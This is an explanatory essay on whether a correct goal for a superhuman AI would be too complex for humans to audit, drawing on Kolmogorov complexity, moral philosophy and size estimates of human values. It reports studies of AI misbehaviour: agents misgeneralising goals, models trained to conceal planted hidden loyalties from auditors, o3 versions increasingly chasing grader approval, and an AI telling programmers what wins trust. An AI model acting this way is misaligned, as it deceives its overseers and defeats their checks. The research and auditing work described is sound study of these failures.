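# Whether a correct goal for a superhuman AI must be too complex for humans to audit

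## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One pessimistic argument in the field is, roughly, that human values are complicated and small mistakes in describing them do great harm, so a goal that captured them would have to be too long for people to check.

Suppose researchers have built an AI more capable than any person. Before letting it act in the world, they extract its goal from its neural network, the large set of numbers that training adjusts and that produces everything the system does. They save the goal in a file. Could anyone read the file and tell whether the goal is correct?

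Nobody can perform that extraction today. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think humanity should back off from building superhuman AI, warn that even a successful extraction would leave a gap, because "reading a mind is a far cry from understanding a mind in detail" (*Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). The argument assumes that the extraction succeeded and concerns the gap that remains.

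### Goals, intended and learned

A goal, or objective, is whatever inside an AI system ranks outcomes and so steers what the system does. When researchers need precision, they write it as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. The system favours outcome A over outcome B when U(A) > U(B). In reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error, the goal is usually written as a reward function R, which gives a number based on the situation the agent was in, the action it took and the situation that followed. Designers write R, and training then adjusts the agent's network so that the agent collects more reward.

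That procedure strengthens whatever earned reward on the training examples rather than copying R into the network, and several different goals may have earned reward equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward function the designers trained on, from the behavioural objective, which is the one the agent appears to optimise in new conditions. They produced a gap between the two in CoinRun, a simple platform video game. Only the coin earned points, 10 of them, and in training it always lay at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. The agent had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the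 coin on every training level.

This failure, goal misgeneralisation, was easy to reduce in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the repair depends on knowing which goals the training levels failed to distinguish. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The training reward had not ranked either above the other, but the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

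*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that, in its formal setting, goal misgeneralisation can arise when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when training minimises the agent's worst expected shortfall from the best achievable reward. Current practical methods do not always achieve this minimum.

A learned goal can also contain much that no designer specified. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, 12 on one object and 96 on two objects in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects at once, including shapes and a colour it had not seen before. The agents' choices were fairly orderly, even though the training reward did not constrain them. When the researchers gave each object a single score, the scores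 predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. These are toy agents with preferences about simple shapes, but a goal extracted from a more capable system might also include preferences that nobody specified, and its designers would want to find them before the system acted on them.

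Language models raise the same difficulty. A model in training may come to pursue the approval of its grader, the program or person that scores its answers, instead of the objective the grader was supposed to measure. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguished between the two goals in versions of OpenAI's model o3 taken from different stages of one training run. They trained each version to believe that the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another, then measured how often it did what each party preferred. Later versions more often did what they believed the grader wanted.

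### How long a description is

Claiming that a goal must be long requires a measure of length that does not depend on how the goal is worded. The standard choice is Kolmogorov complexity, which Andrey Kolmogorov and two others arrived at independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008), a survey of the field, gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A program can print these in a loop, so it needs about 13 bits for the number of repetitions (the base-2 logarithm of 10,000) and a small fixed amount for the loop. A record of 10,000 coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

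The definition extends from strings to functions. For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f's value on any input to any requested precision. A goal is a function from outcomes to numbers, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity too.

That number depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant C such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

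for every x, because a program in one language can begin with a compiler for the other. C depends on the pair of languages and stays the same however long x is. For longer and longer strings, then, the choice of language stops mattering. For one particular object it may matter a lot, and Grünwald and Vitányi caution that a bare statement of the form "this object has complexity b" is not very meaningful. A goal is one particular object. Someone could design a language with a one-word command for "whatever humans value", and in that language the goal would be one word long. All the missing length would sit in the compiler.

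Anyone who calls human values complex has to mean complex in an ordinary programming language, one with no built-in command that outputs those values. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky and others last edited in 2016, uses Python. No program can compute K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, for every x. Finding a short program proves that x is simple, but failing to find one after a long search doesn't by itself prove that x is complex.

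The length of a description also depends on what its reader already has. Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) notes that in the limiting case where y is x itself, no more information is needed, because the program only has to copy its input to its output. Suppose instead that x is a random string of a million bits, and y is a disk that holds x and 999 other such strings. K(x) is about a million bits, but K(x|y) is only about ten, enough to give x's number on the disk, plus a small overhead. Those ten bits describe x only to a reader who has the disk. An AI and the person auditing it may not have the same background information, so a description that is sufficient for the AI may not be sufficient for the auditor.

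### Reading, testing and comparing

An audit is any procedure by which people gain justified confidence that a goal is correct. Quite different procedures fit that definition.

People might read the goal, which means taking a description of it in code, equations or prose and understanding it well enough to judge it. So far, researchers can read only limited information out of a network. Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square on a grid. Using probes, which are small decoders that recover information from a network's internal activity, they recovered a coarse map with approximate positions for the agent and the goal square, as well as several planned moves. They already knew the goal because they had set the task.

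People can test an AI system's behaviour without a description of its goal, by putting the system in many situations and watching what it does. Much current work called "alignment auditing" takes this approach. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) use the term for investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that inspect a model's internals helped with some of the models but did less well overall than the best prompting tools. A correct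 guess in this benchmark identifies one odd behaviour but does not establish that a whole goal is right.

Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence about goals. A mouse that turns left in a maze may want the cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the right. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the general point that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal and a world model (the system's learned representation of the world). Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both from behaviour alone, even in principle. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with the wrong goal may behave well because good behaviour is useful to that goal, for instance while people are testing it.

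The remaining option is to compare the extracted goal U with a second function V that people have some reason to trust, and check whether the two rank outcomes alike. An obvious candidate for V is a human-value model, a separate model that predicts how people would judge outcomes. Nobody has to understand the inner workings of either function. Programmers do something similar when they check that a fast, obscure sorting routine gives the same output as a slow one they trust. The comparison requires a V good enough to serve as the standard and, unlike a behavioural test, access to U itself.

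### The four premises

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises.

1. Human values have no short self-contained description.
2. A small error in a description of human values loses most of the value when a powerful system optimises that description.
3. A correct goal must therefore itself contain a description of about that length.
4. Auditing a goal means understanding its description, and people cannot understand a description of that length.

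Conclusion: people cannot audit a correct goal.

Premise 1 is the thesis that alignment researchers call the complexity of value. "Self-contained" means that the description can't rely on useful information from outside itself, so the relevant quantity is K(x) in an ordinary language. The Arbital entry supports the thesis with a counting argument and with past failures to reduce human values to one principle.

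Premise 2 is the fragility of value. The entry illustrates it with an imaginary 1,000-byte exact definition of worthwhile happiness. An AI with only 950 of those bytes might produce 0% of the value instead of 95%, for example because the missing bytes specified that a conscious observer must experience the life. Without premise 2, designers could settle for a short approximation of human values and accept a small loss.

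Premise 3 applies the claim about human values to the AI's goal. In Arbital's version, the AI's preferences "would need to contain a large amount of data". This version covers an AI that must be complete when its builders finish it, without looking at humans again. The AI's knowledge is separate from its goal, so a superhuman system might predict human judgements perfectly and still have a goal that gives them no weight.

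The entry itself concludes that there may be no simple hand-coded goal that achieves an adequate amount of value, which is a claim about building a goal. Premise 4 adds a conclusion about checking one. If the premise holds, any goal short enough for the researchers with the file to read would be wrong.

Whether the conclusion follows turns on what three of the words mean.

The meaning of "correct" affects premise 3. A goal is correct if a superhuman AI's strong pursuit of it would be good by human standards, but this definition doesn't specify how good. Arbital mentions 90% of the potential value, "or even 20%", as adequate. The goal will probably need to cover most of what people care about if the AI is meant to bring about most of what could be good in the future, but it may need to cover less if the AI is meant to do a limited job and leave the rest of the world alone.

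The meaning of "contain" also affects premise 3. A goal can contain a description of human values by spelling it out, or it can hold a pointer, a short description that picks out something already represented elsewhere, as the ten bits pick out a string on the disk. Arbital's wording is that there is "no simple and non-meta solution". In a comment on the entry, Yudkowsky explains that "meta" covers proposals with a level of indirection, such as an AI that models human minds and works out what people want. Premise 3, as stated, makes no exception for such proposals.

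The meaning of "audit" affects premise 4. If auditing means only reading, the length of the goal is an obstacle almost by definition. If it also includes testing and comparison, which do not require anyone to understand a description of the goal, the premise needs a further argument that these procedures also fail for long goals.

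## Whether human values can be compressed into a simple rule

Premise 1 is that human values have no short, self-contained description. Arbital supports it with two claims. The first, intrinsic complexity, is that what people value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The second, incompressibility, is that attempts to reduce those values to one elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction to an AI will happen to bring about good outcomes either. The second claim has to cover instructions because a goal quite unlike human values could still, by luck, produce a world that people would like.

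### From a list of values to a definition

The case that human values are intrinsically complex begins with a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake. Its eighteen entries include health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and a good reputation. The list would shrink if most of these mattered only as means to one of the others. For example, people may want freedom only because free people tend to be happier.

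Arbital tests such a reduction by considering a powerful agent that cares only about the supposed end, in this case happiness. A weak agent that could only nudge the world towards happiness might well add some freedom. A powerful one would seek the most happiness possible, and would fill the world with brains that are maximally happy and have no freedom. Anyone who finds that outcome lacking values something besides happiness.

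The list is therefore hard to shorten, but it is still only eighteen short phrases. The phrases can be short because the reader already knows what friendship is, just as ten bits can identify a long string for someone who has the disk containing it. A program without that background would need definitions that separate the valuable forms of each item from the worthless ones, and according to the entry, those definitions would not fit on a page of Python.

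The entry illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary conversation in which programmers ask an AI to produce "worthwhile happiness". The AI proposes to fill the universe with tiny reinforcement-learning programs that receive high rewards. After explanations and labelled examples, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after further explanations and examples, a person living in a simulation. The programmers then explain that beliefs should be true and relationships real, and the AI asks what makes a human relationship good.

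Arbital calls this "a very bad example", useful only for the intuition. It stipulates that the AI could not have worked out each answer from the previous ones, so each answer adds information. But the story doesn't show how many answers there would be, or whether a rule that nobody thought of would have generated them all. The entry also compares the task to hand-coding a rule that recognises cats in pictures, which it calls impossible. Programs do recognise cats, using rules they learned in training that nobody wrote. The comparison therefore suggests that a definition would be too long to write by hand, but not that a machine couldn't hold one.

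The length of a definition depends largely on how its parts interact. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, considers someone who chooses a product by 24 criteria, such as safety, beauty and price. If the criteria simply add up, 24 weights describe the chooser's values. Heylighen suspects that they combine in more complicated ways. In the worst case, every combination needs its own score, which means 2²⁴ (16,777,216) scores even if each criterion is only met or unmet. He also argues that nobody could specify a complete utility function for the real world, because interacting variables produce too many outcomes to evaluate. This doesn't show that the definition must be long. A short rule for multiplication covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, so the number of cases matters less than whether they follow a pattern.

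Arbital gives a more general reason to doubt that such a pattern exists for values. Ideal factual reasoning has a simple core: prefer simpler hypotheses, and shift belief towards those that match the evidence. Human brains evolved to handle questions such as which snakes are poisonous, yet they later worked out general relativity. According to the thesis, values have no such core, so an AI that learns to act well on moral problems A, B and C may have learned only what those problems required, and may go wrong on an unfamiliar problem D. If it does give good moral answers far from its training, the entry recommends suspicion, because the AI has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

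This contrast is some evidence that value has no core, but it is weak, because people weighed evidence for millennia before anyone wrote down a formula for doing so. Good answers from a model also need not be grounds for suspicion. Heylighen thinks that language models absorb human values implicitly from their training text. A model that did so could answer well without deception because it held a great deal of information about values, which is compatible with premise 1.

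### Counting short descriptions

For incompressibility, Arbital offers a counting argument. Most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter description, because there aren't enough short descriptions to go round.

A 1,000-byte string has 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such strings. Saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits, which leaves programs of at most 7,920 bits. The number of those is

2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2⁷⁹²⁰ = 2⁷⁹²¹ − 1.

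Each program outputs at most one string, so the share of strings that these programs can produce is below 2⁷⁹²¹ / 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or one in 2⁷⁹ (about one in 6 × 10²³). The entry's figure of "fewer than 1 in 1024" is true but much looser than it needs to be, and looks like the figure for saving ten bits.

The counting argument holds for a string drawn at random, with every string equally likely, but human values didn't arise that way. Data can look random and still have a short description. The first thousand bytes of π in binary look like noise, yet a short program can print them. An astronomer before Newton could have used the same argument to conclude that a table of planetary positions almost certainly had no short description, but Newton's laws and a few starting measurements can predict those positions.

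The 1,000-byte figure may also be circular. If it is the length of the shortest exact specification of some value, that specification is incompressible by definition, and the figure is no further evidence that the value can't be compressed. If it is only the length of the shortest specification anyone has found, a shorter one may exist.

Only a tiny fraction of the value systems a creature could have are simple, so anyone who thinks human values are simple bears the burden of proof. They should be able to name something about the origin of human values that favours simplicity. Arbital claims no more than this, and concedes that there is "no central demonstration" that every proposed reduction must fail.

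### Many motives from one criterion

Human values originated in a process with a simple criterion. Natural selection favours genes according to their inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies they leave, including copies in relatives. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why the creatures shaped by natural selection did not come to have that criterion as their goal.

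A creature could in principle want only fitness. It would eat because it knew that starving animals leave no offspring, and it would have no interest in sex with contraception. But it would need to understand how food and sex lead to descendants, and brains were learning from rewards for millions of years before any could understand this. So selection built in rewards that came soon after the behaviour and had gone along with reproduction in the ancestral environment, such as the pleasant taste of sugar. When brains capable of planning appeared, they planned how to get more of the rewards they already had. Heylighen gives a similar account, in which a bitter taste, rather than death by poisoning, stops an animal from eating a berry.

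The result, in Yudkowsky's phrase, was "a thousand shards of desire", including curiosity, music, status and love of one's children, which people pursue whether or not doing so helps them reproduce. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Training on a simple criterion can produce goals much messier than the criterion.

This history removes the most obvious reason to expect simple values, but it is a history of motives, and not every motive is a value. For example, people who easily become addicted to gambling may not want a superhuman AI to preserve that tendency. With enough reflection, people might disown many more of their motives, perhaps even their dislike of repetition, though some are sure they would keep that dislike and their sympathy for strangers. Nobody knows which motives people would keep after such reflection, so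 despite the evolutionary case, human values could still be simpler than the motives they came from.

The complexity of human life also does not show that human values take long to describe, because simple goals can have intricate results. The LessWrong wiki, a reference work attached to the online forum LessWrong, grants in its definition of the thesis that simple rules such as the desire to survive can summarise many human choices. Wei Dai, a writer on the forum, made the general point in the title of a post, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. An agent could also have complex values but create a monotonous future, if it had every ordinary human value plus an overriding wish to fill the universe with identical copies of a single pleasant experience.

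In the other direction, the mathematics gives a limit. Let S be a finite set of possible outcomes and U a goal. A program can go through S, compute U for each outcome and print the best one, with a fixed rule for ties. Hence

K(best outcome) ≤ K(U) + K(S) + c,

where c is a small constant. If both the goal and the set of options have short descriptions, so does the best outcome, however elaborate it looks. In the real world the set of options has a very long description, since what an agent can do depends on where everything is. An agent with the simple goal of spreading across the galaxy would need a plan full of details about particular stars, and those details would come from the galaxy. The variety of human cuisines and legal systems could likewise owe much to circumstances. Better evidence for premise 1 comes from asking people to compare outcomes, as the test with freedom and happiness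 does.

### Short programs that nobody could run

Premise 1 may be false if taken literally, and Arbital describes how. A very small program, a Turing machine with about 100 states, could perhaps simulate whole evolutionary histories, generate a hundred billion intelligent species and pick out one that resembles humanity. Specifying that species by its position in the list would take only about 37 bits. If this worked, human values would have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, because that measure counts a program's length and ignores how long it runs.

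According to the entry, the thesis is true if people using feasible and acceptable development methods have no reliably knowable way to write an AI's preferences as a low-complexity structure and still achieve enough of the possible value. The simulation is not feasible because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power, and it is not acceptable because it would create and discard vast numbers of beings who might be conscious.

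Time-bounded complexity, Kᵗ(x), is a standard way to express the restriction on computing. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, so it is never smaller than K(x) and may be far larger. Premise 1 is much easier to defend as a claim about Kᵗ, with t set to a number of steps that a real computer could run. This change doesn't weaken the wider argument, because the small program would also be useless to an auditor. Someone could read all 100 states in an afternoon and learn nothing about what values the program encoded, because the only apparent way to find out would be to run it.

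The words "reliably knowable" weaken the thesis further. If human values do reduce to one line but nobody can tell which line, the thesis is still true, because the builders of an AI would have to work from their present, untidy knowledge. A commenter on the entry argues that this is plainly the situation whether or not values are that simple. Even if everyone were certain that they wanted only diamonds, the commenter says, nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to one specification of that wish. This makes the thesis easier to defend, but it also makes it partly a claim about what people know now, which research in ethics could change.

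### Theories with a single value

Some philosophers think they know a simple rule that captures human values. Monists about value hold that only one kind of thing is good in itself. For Jeremy Bentham it was pleasure. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed that human values come down to increasing the compression of sensory information.

A serious argument for monism is that people can choose well or badly between a friendship and a career, so something must make the two comparable. A single underlying value would make them comparable. But the philosopher James Okapal describes an alternative, defended by Ruth Chang, in which each conflict has a more comprehensive value that includes the conflicting values as parts. Different conflicts can call for different comprehensive values, so reasonable choice doesn't require one master value, and a complete description of human values might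 need many.

Critics usually reply that monists have mistaken one part of the good, or a common means to it, for the whole. Against hedonism, they rely on cases like the brains in permanent bliss. A hedonist can answer that our intuition about such cases is unreliable. People evolved where freedom and happiness mostly went together, so their unease at a world with only one of them is a leftover that the evolutionary story predicts. More cases can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about how much weight reactions to cases deserve. For an AI's goal, though, "correct" means good by human standards, so the hedonist has to show that people would accept the bliss after thinking it over.

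Even a single value may not have a short definition. "Maximise pleasure" is two words, but a program would have to distinguish pleasure from a high number in a reinforcement-learning program, and nobody has a definition that does this. Such a definition might be short, or it might contain most of a theory of consciousness. Theories on which the good is whatever satisfies people's preferences look even shorter, because they refer to those preferences without spelling them out. This indirection, which Arbital sets aside as "meta", bears on premise 3.

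### Whether ethics can be codified

Moral philosophers have argued about a nearby question for decades, without reference to programs: can anyone write down what a good person knows?

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no one can compress human values into a simple rule. On his view, being kind means reliably seeing what a situation requires. Someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend has noticed that the friend's trouble is what matters here. On another evening something else would matter more, and no fixed ranking covers every case. He argues that however subtle the code, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike even its author as wrong, though the author hasn't changed their mind.

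McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that consistent judgement need not rest on a formula. A pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004, 1,008. The pupil's answers up to 1,000 fitted the rule as others understand it, so even in arithmetic, no finite stretch of behaviour guarantees how someone will go on. People rely instead on a shared sense of what is similar to what. If that is enough for arithmetic, McDowell sees no reason to demand a formula behind ethics.

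McDowell's claim is different from premise 1. He is talking about principles from which a person could deduce what to do. A program that reproduced a virtuous person's judgements, perhaps by simulating the person's brain, would not be a set of principles in that sense, and he allows that science might find physical mechanisms behind behaviour. So ethics could resist codification and still have a finite description. But his view suggests that the description might not help anyone who read it. He writes that any attempt to put a conception of how to live into words needs examples followed by an "and so on" that appeals to a hearer who has already caught on. How much an auditor could learn from a description might therefore depend more on whether the auditor had already caught on than on how long the description was.

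Jonathan Dancy's particularism goes further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains his main argument, which starts from the holism of reasons. The fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. It counts in favor of the remark when the audience is appreciative, but may stop counting if the remark is offensive. Dancy holds that any consideration could change its force in this way.

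Holism by itself adds little length, because a short rule can make a consideration depend on context, as an "if" statement does in a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Immanuel Kant as an example. He arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action when its pursuit is consistent with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing. A description of human values would be long if such conditions kept multiplying without a pattern. Richard Holton has proposed a view close to that extreme, in which every moral truth has a principle that explains it but no finite set of principles explains them all. If he is right, and no other finite procedure gives the right verdicts either, then human values have no complete finite description, and a file could hold only an approximation.

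In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that right actions must share a pattern in their descriptive, non-moral features. People's moral judgements change with descriptive information. For example, people may call an action wrong when told that it breaks a promise, change their minds on learning that it saved a life, and change them back on learning that many more people died as a result. People also learn words like "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases. The three philosophers think the best explanation for how people do this so consistently is that the examples have some descriptive feature in common, which learners pick up and project onto new cases.

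The pattern may be a disjunction, as when every game has at least one of several features, and it can be enormously complex, as Tsu (2012) reports in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. But without some limit on complexity, the claim that a pattern exists becomes trivial. Philosophers on both sides agree that two actions can't differ morally without differing in some other way, so a list of every possible action with its verdict would be a true generalisation. Such a list compresses nothing, so the pattern matters only if it is shorter than the list of cases it covers.

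Tsu, who defends the particularists, collects several other explanations of how people apply concepts to new cases. They may compare a case with typical examples, which would explain why people recognise a robin as a bird faster than a penguin. They may use defaults with exceptions, such as "birds fly". Or the cases may belong together because of something about the people judging them. For example, an outsider could watch an elderly man in colourful costume dance for his aged parents and not see why a Chinese observer calls it filial piety.

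These arguments count against a feature that every instance shares, but not against a finite procedure, which is all that a description of human values needs to be. The procedure could be comparison with stored examples, or a list of defaults and exceptions. If the instances are united only by how judges respond to them, the description has to include enough about the judges to reproduce their responses, which could make it very long. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* distinguishes two claims: that evaluative concepts match no non-evaluative pattern, even in principle, and that they match one too complex for language or thought to capture. The second does not imply the first. Premise 1 requires only the second, so it can be true even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right.

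Learning does limit the length of the pattern, though in a way that depends on the learner. Let B be the state of a learner before any moral teaching, E everything the learner then experiences (including chance events in the brain), and f the resulting capacity to judge. Anyone with complete descriptions of B and E could in principle compute f by running the learning process, so

K(f) ≤ K(B) + K(E) + c, and K(f|B) ≤ K(E) + c.

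McDowell stresses that moral teaching consists of only a few examples and some talk about why each was the thing to do. If E is small, human values can be described briefly to a reader who already has B. But B contains human nature and, on his account, a form of life that teacher and pupil share. A computer that started without these would need them spelled out, or at least the parts that affect moral judgement.

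These inequalities give an upper bound on the length but no lower bound. The evidence for a lower bound is more modest. Jay Garfield objected to the three philosophers that finite minds could hardly learn an enormously complex common feature. Tsu adds that if the feature were short and clear, it would be puzzling that nobody has managed to state it. The inequality for K(f|B) removes much of Garfield's difficulty, since a learner who already has most of something very long can acquire the rest from brief lessons. The failure to state a short rule remains the best reason to believe premise 1, though centuries of failed attempts don't prove it.

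## How long a full description would be and whether people could read it

Premise 1 is only that human values have no short description. A full description might fill a shelf or a data centre, and whether people could read it depends partly on its length. Nobody has measured that length, but there are a few rough estimates, which differ mainly in how much work they leave to the reader or the computer.

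### The genome as an upper bound

Dearnaley, in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, starts with an upper limit from biology on the length of a description of human values. Someone with unlimited computing power could simulate human societies from the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to support farming, some basic biochemistry and a few facts about the Earth's climate. They could then study the simulated people to learn, in any detail they liked, what those people value. Dearnaley puts the starting data at roughly 10 gigabytes. The human genome makes up less than a tenth of this. It has about three billion letters, and each takes two bits because there are four possible letters, so the total is about 750 million bytes.

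Dearnaley thinks this limit could be ten or a hundred times too high. Much human DNA probably has little effect, and some of the rest is predictable, since enough random changes to a genome will almost always kill the organism. But he acknowledges that the limit leaves out history and culture. Simulated people would grow up in simulated societies with their own pasts, so the researcher would learn the values of some possible human society. Identifying the values of people alive today would take more data.

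The main obstacle is the computation required. An adult body has about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Even at one operation per atom per step, simulating one second of one person's life takes 7 × 10⁴² operations. A machine that does 10¹⁸ operations a second, about as fast as the fastest supercomputers, would need more than ten million times the age of the universe to finish. Dearnaley expects a very capable AI to find shortcuts that reduce this by many orders of magnitude, but has no way to tell how large the reduction would be or whether it would be enough.

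Like the 100-state machine that might simulate evolution, the genome therefore sets an upper limit on K but not on the time-bounded measure, Kᵗ. An auditor could store all 10 gigabytes on a phone and still not know how much freedom people would give up for more happiness.

### Textbooks, zoos and parents

For this reason Dearnaley also estimates how much information an AI only slightly more capable than people would need, in a form it could use. The modest standard is that people should be justified in trusting the AI to do something like cure cancer without killing them or causing consequences they would refuse to accept.

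For a high estimate, Dearnaley imagines giving the AI a hundred 1,000-page textbooks on each of a hundred subjects relevant to treating people well, such as medicine, ergonomics and sociology. Those 10,000 books come to about 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte (10¹² bytes) if they have plenty of pictures. Compression would shrink the text by less than a factor of ten.

The low estimate is based on zookeeping. Zookeepers keep most kinds of animal alive, and breed many of them, without simulating anything. Dearnaley guesses that a competent AI could learn to look after one species from ten long books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, which is about 100 million (10⁸) bytes. Life in a zoo is poor, but humans in the AI's care could complain and make suggestions, and an AI that cared and listened could give them a better life than that.

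Dearnaley gets about the same figure from parenting. A handful of good books, perhaps 10 million bytes, can noticeably change how people bring up children, so he puts everything parents have learned about the job at around ten times that, or 100 million bytes. Parents also have instincts, but he guesses that these contribute less than learning, because people whose own parents were bad are often bad parents themselves.

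The resulting range, 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, would fit on a USB stick. These are guesses about the size of a library, though, and a library presupposes a reader. A parenting book never explains what crying is. Dearnaley deals with this by giving the AI a language model that can predict how people would react to things, and doesn't count the model's size, since other people will build such models anyway. That is reasonable for someone planning a research project, but it makes the figure a conditional complexity, K(values | language model). Premise 1 is about a description that relies on nothing outside itself, and for that the model has to go back in:

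K(values) ≤ K(language model) + K(values | language model) + c.

The first term may well be the larger. A commenter on the 2026 post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* points out that language models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) hold a decent approximation of what people mean by goodness. At one byte per parameter, that is 8 gigabytes. Those bytes also hold everything else the model has learned, including French and chemistry, so the part that concerns values must be smaller, though nobody has worked out by how much.

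This is a better upper bound than the genome because an ordinary computer can run the model. But a model that is a decent approximation may answer everyday moral questions well and still misjudge the strange outcomes that a superhuman AI could bring about. Premise 2 concerns how serious such errors would be. If a decent approximation is good enough, a usable self-contained description needs at most about 10¹⁰ bytes; otherwise, the model's size sets no upper limit on the length of a correct one.

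### Few dimensions and a short reward function

The post itself defends a more optimistic idea, that human values are low-dimensional. Suppose a person's reward in a situation s is a weighted sum of k features of that situation:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Each φ scores one feature, such as warmth or company, and each w is the weight the person gives it. The post's hypothesis is that evolution had to steer behaviour through a small number of channels in the brain, so k might be closer to 10 than to 1,000. If so, an AI could learn the weights from a manageable amount of human behaviour.

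To put numbers on this, the post uses a formula that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved for a method in which a program learns from an expert's demonstrations. To come within ε of the expert's total reward, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, each a complete record of the expert at work. The discount γ sets how much later rewards count. A discount of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead.

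The formula follows from how sampling works. The program estimates how much of each feature the expert accumulates over time. If a feature's score runs from 0 to 1, that total is at most 1/(1 − γ). To keep the combined error within bounds, the program must estimate each of the k averages to within ε/(2√k). Halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples, which is why the formula has k in the numerator and the square of ε(1 − γ) in the denominator. The logarithm accounts for the chance that any of the k estimates is badly off.

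With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the number of demonstrations comes to about 120 million for ten features and about 21 billion for 1,000. The post concludes that if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed".

The formula doesn't support that conclusion, because it gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for any features and any expert, and a learner might need far fewer. The post also calls ε = 0.1 a 10% tolerance, but ε is an absolute amount of reward. At this discount the total reward can reach 100, so a shortfall of 0.1 is a thousandth of the maximum. Allowing a shortfall of 10, which is a tenth of the maximum, divides both results by 10,000, to about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features and 2.1 million for 1,000.

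The method also does not have to find the expert's weights. It guarantees that the program will do about as well as the expert, but it may achieve this with different weights, so anyone who wanted to know the program's goal would still have to find it out.

Even a small k would not make the description short, because the formula takes the features as given. A hedonist's values have one dimension, however long the definition of pleasure is. The post quotes a finding from *Alignment is Localized* that four components, about 15% of the variance, reproduced nearly the whole effect of training a model on human preferences, but those components work inside a model that already has its concepts. Researchers have also found single directions in a model's internal activity that track how good or bad something is. Another commenter points out that a model probably has only one or a few directions for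 "elephant" as well, and nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. Someone replying in the same discussion concedes that the description of each dimension can be long, though not arbitrarily long.

The post also suggests a test in which researchers ask people a long series of questions about which of two options is better and measure how well the earlier answers predict the later ones. If k is about 10, the predictions should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. That result would be good news for anyone training an AI on human choices. An auditor could learn from it how many weights there were to read, but not the length of the definitions those weights apply to.

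A related argument starts from the brain's innate rewards. According to a footnote in the post, the neuroscience-minded alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the part of the brain that issues them might amount to thousands of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few hundred thousand bytes, well below any of the other figures. But a person's values also depend on a lifetime of experience, which takes a great deal of data to describe. A short reward function is therefore compatible with learned values of almost any length that the brain can hold. In language models, for example, the objective in the first stage of training, to predict the next piece of text, fits on one line, but the resulting networks hold gigabytes.

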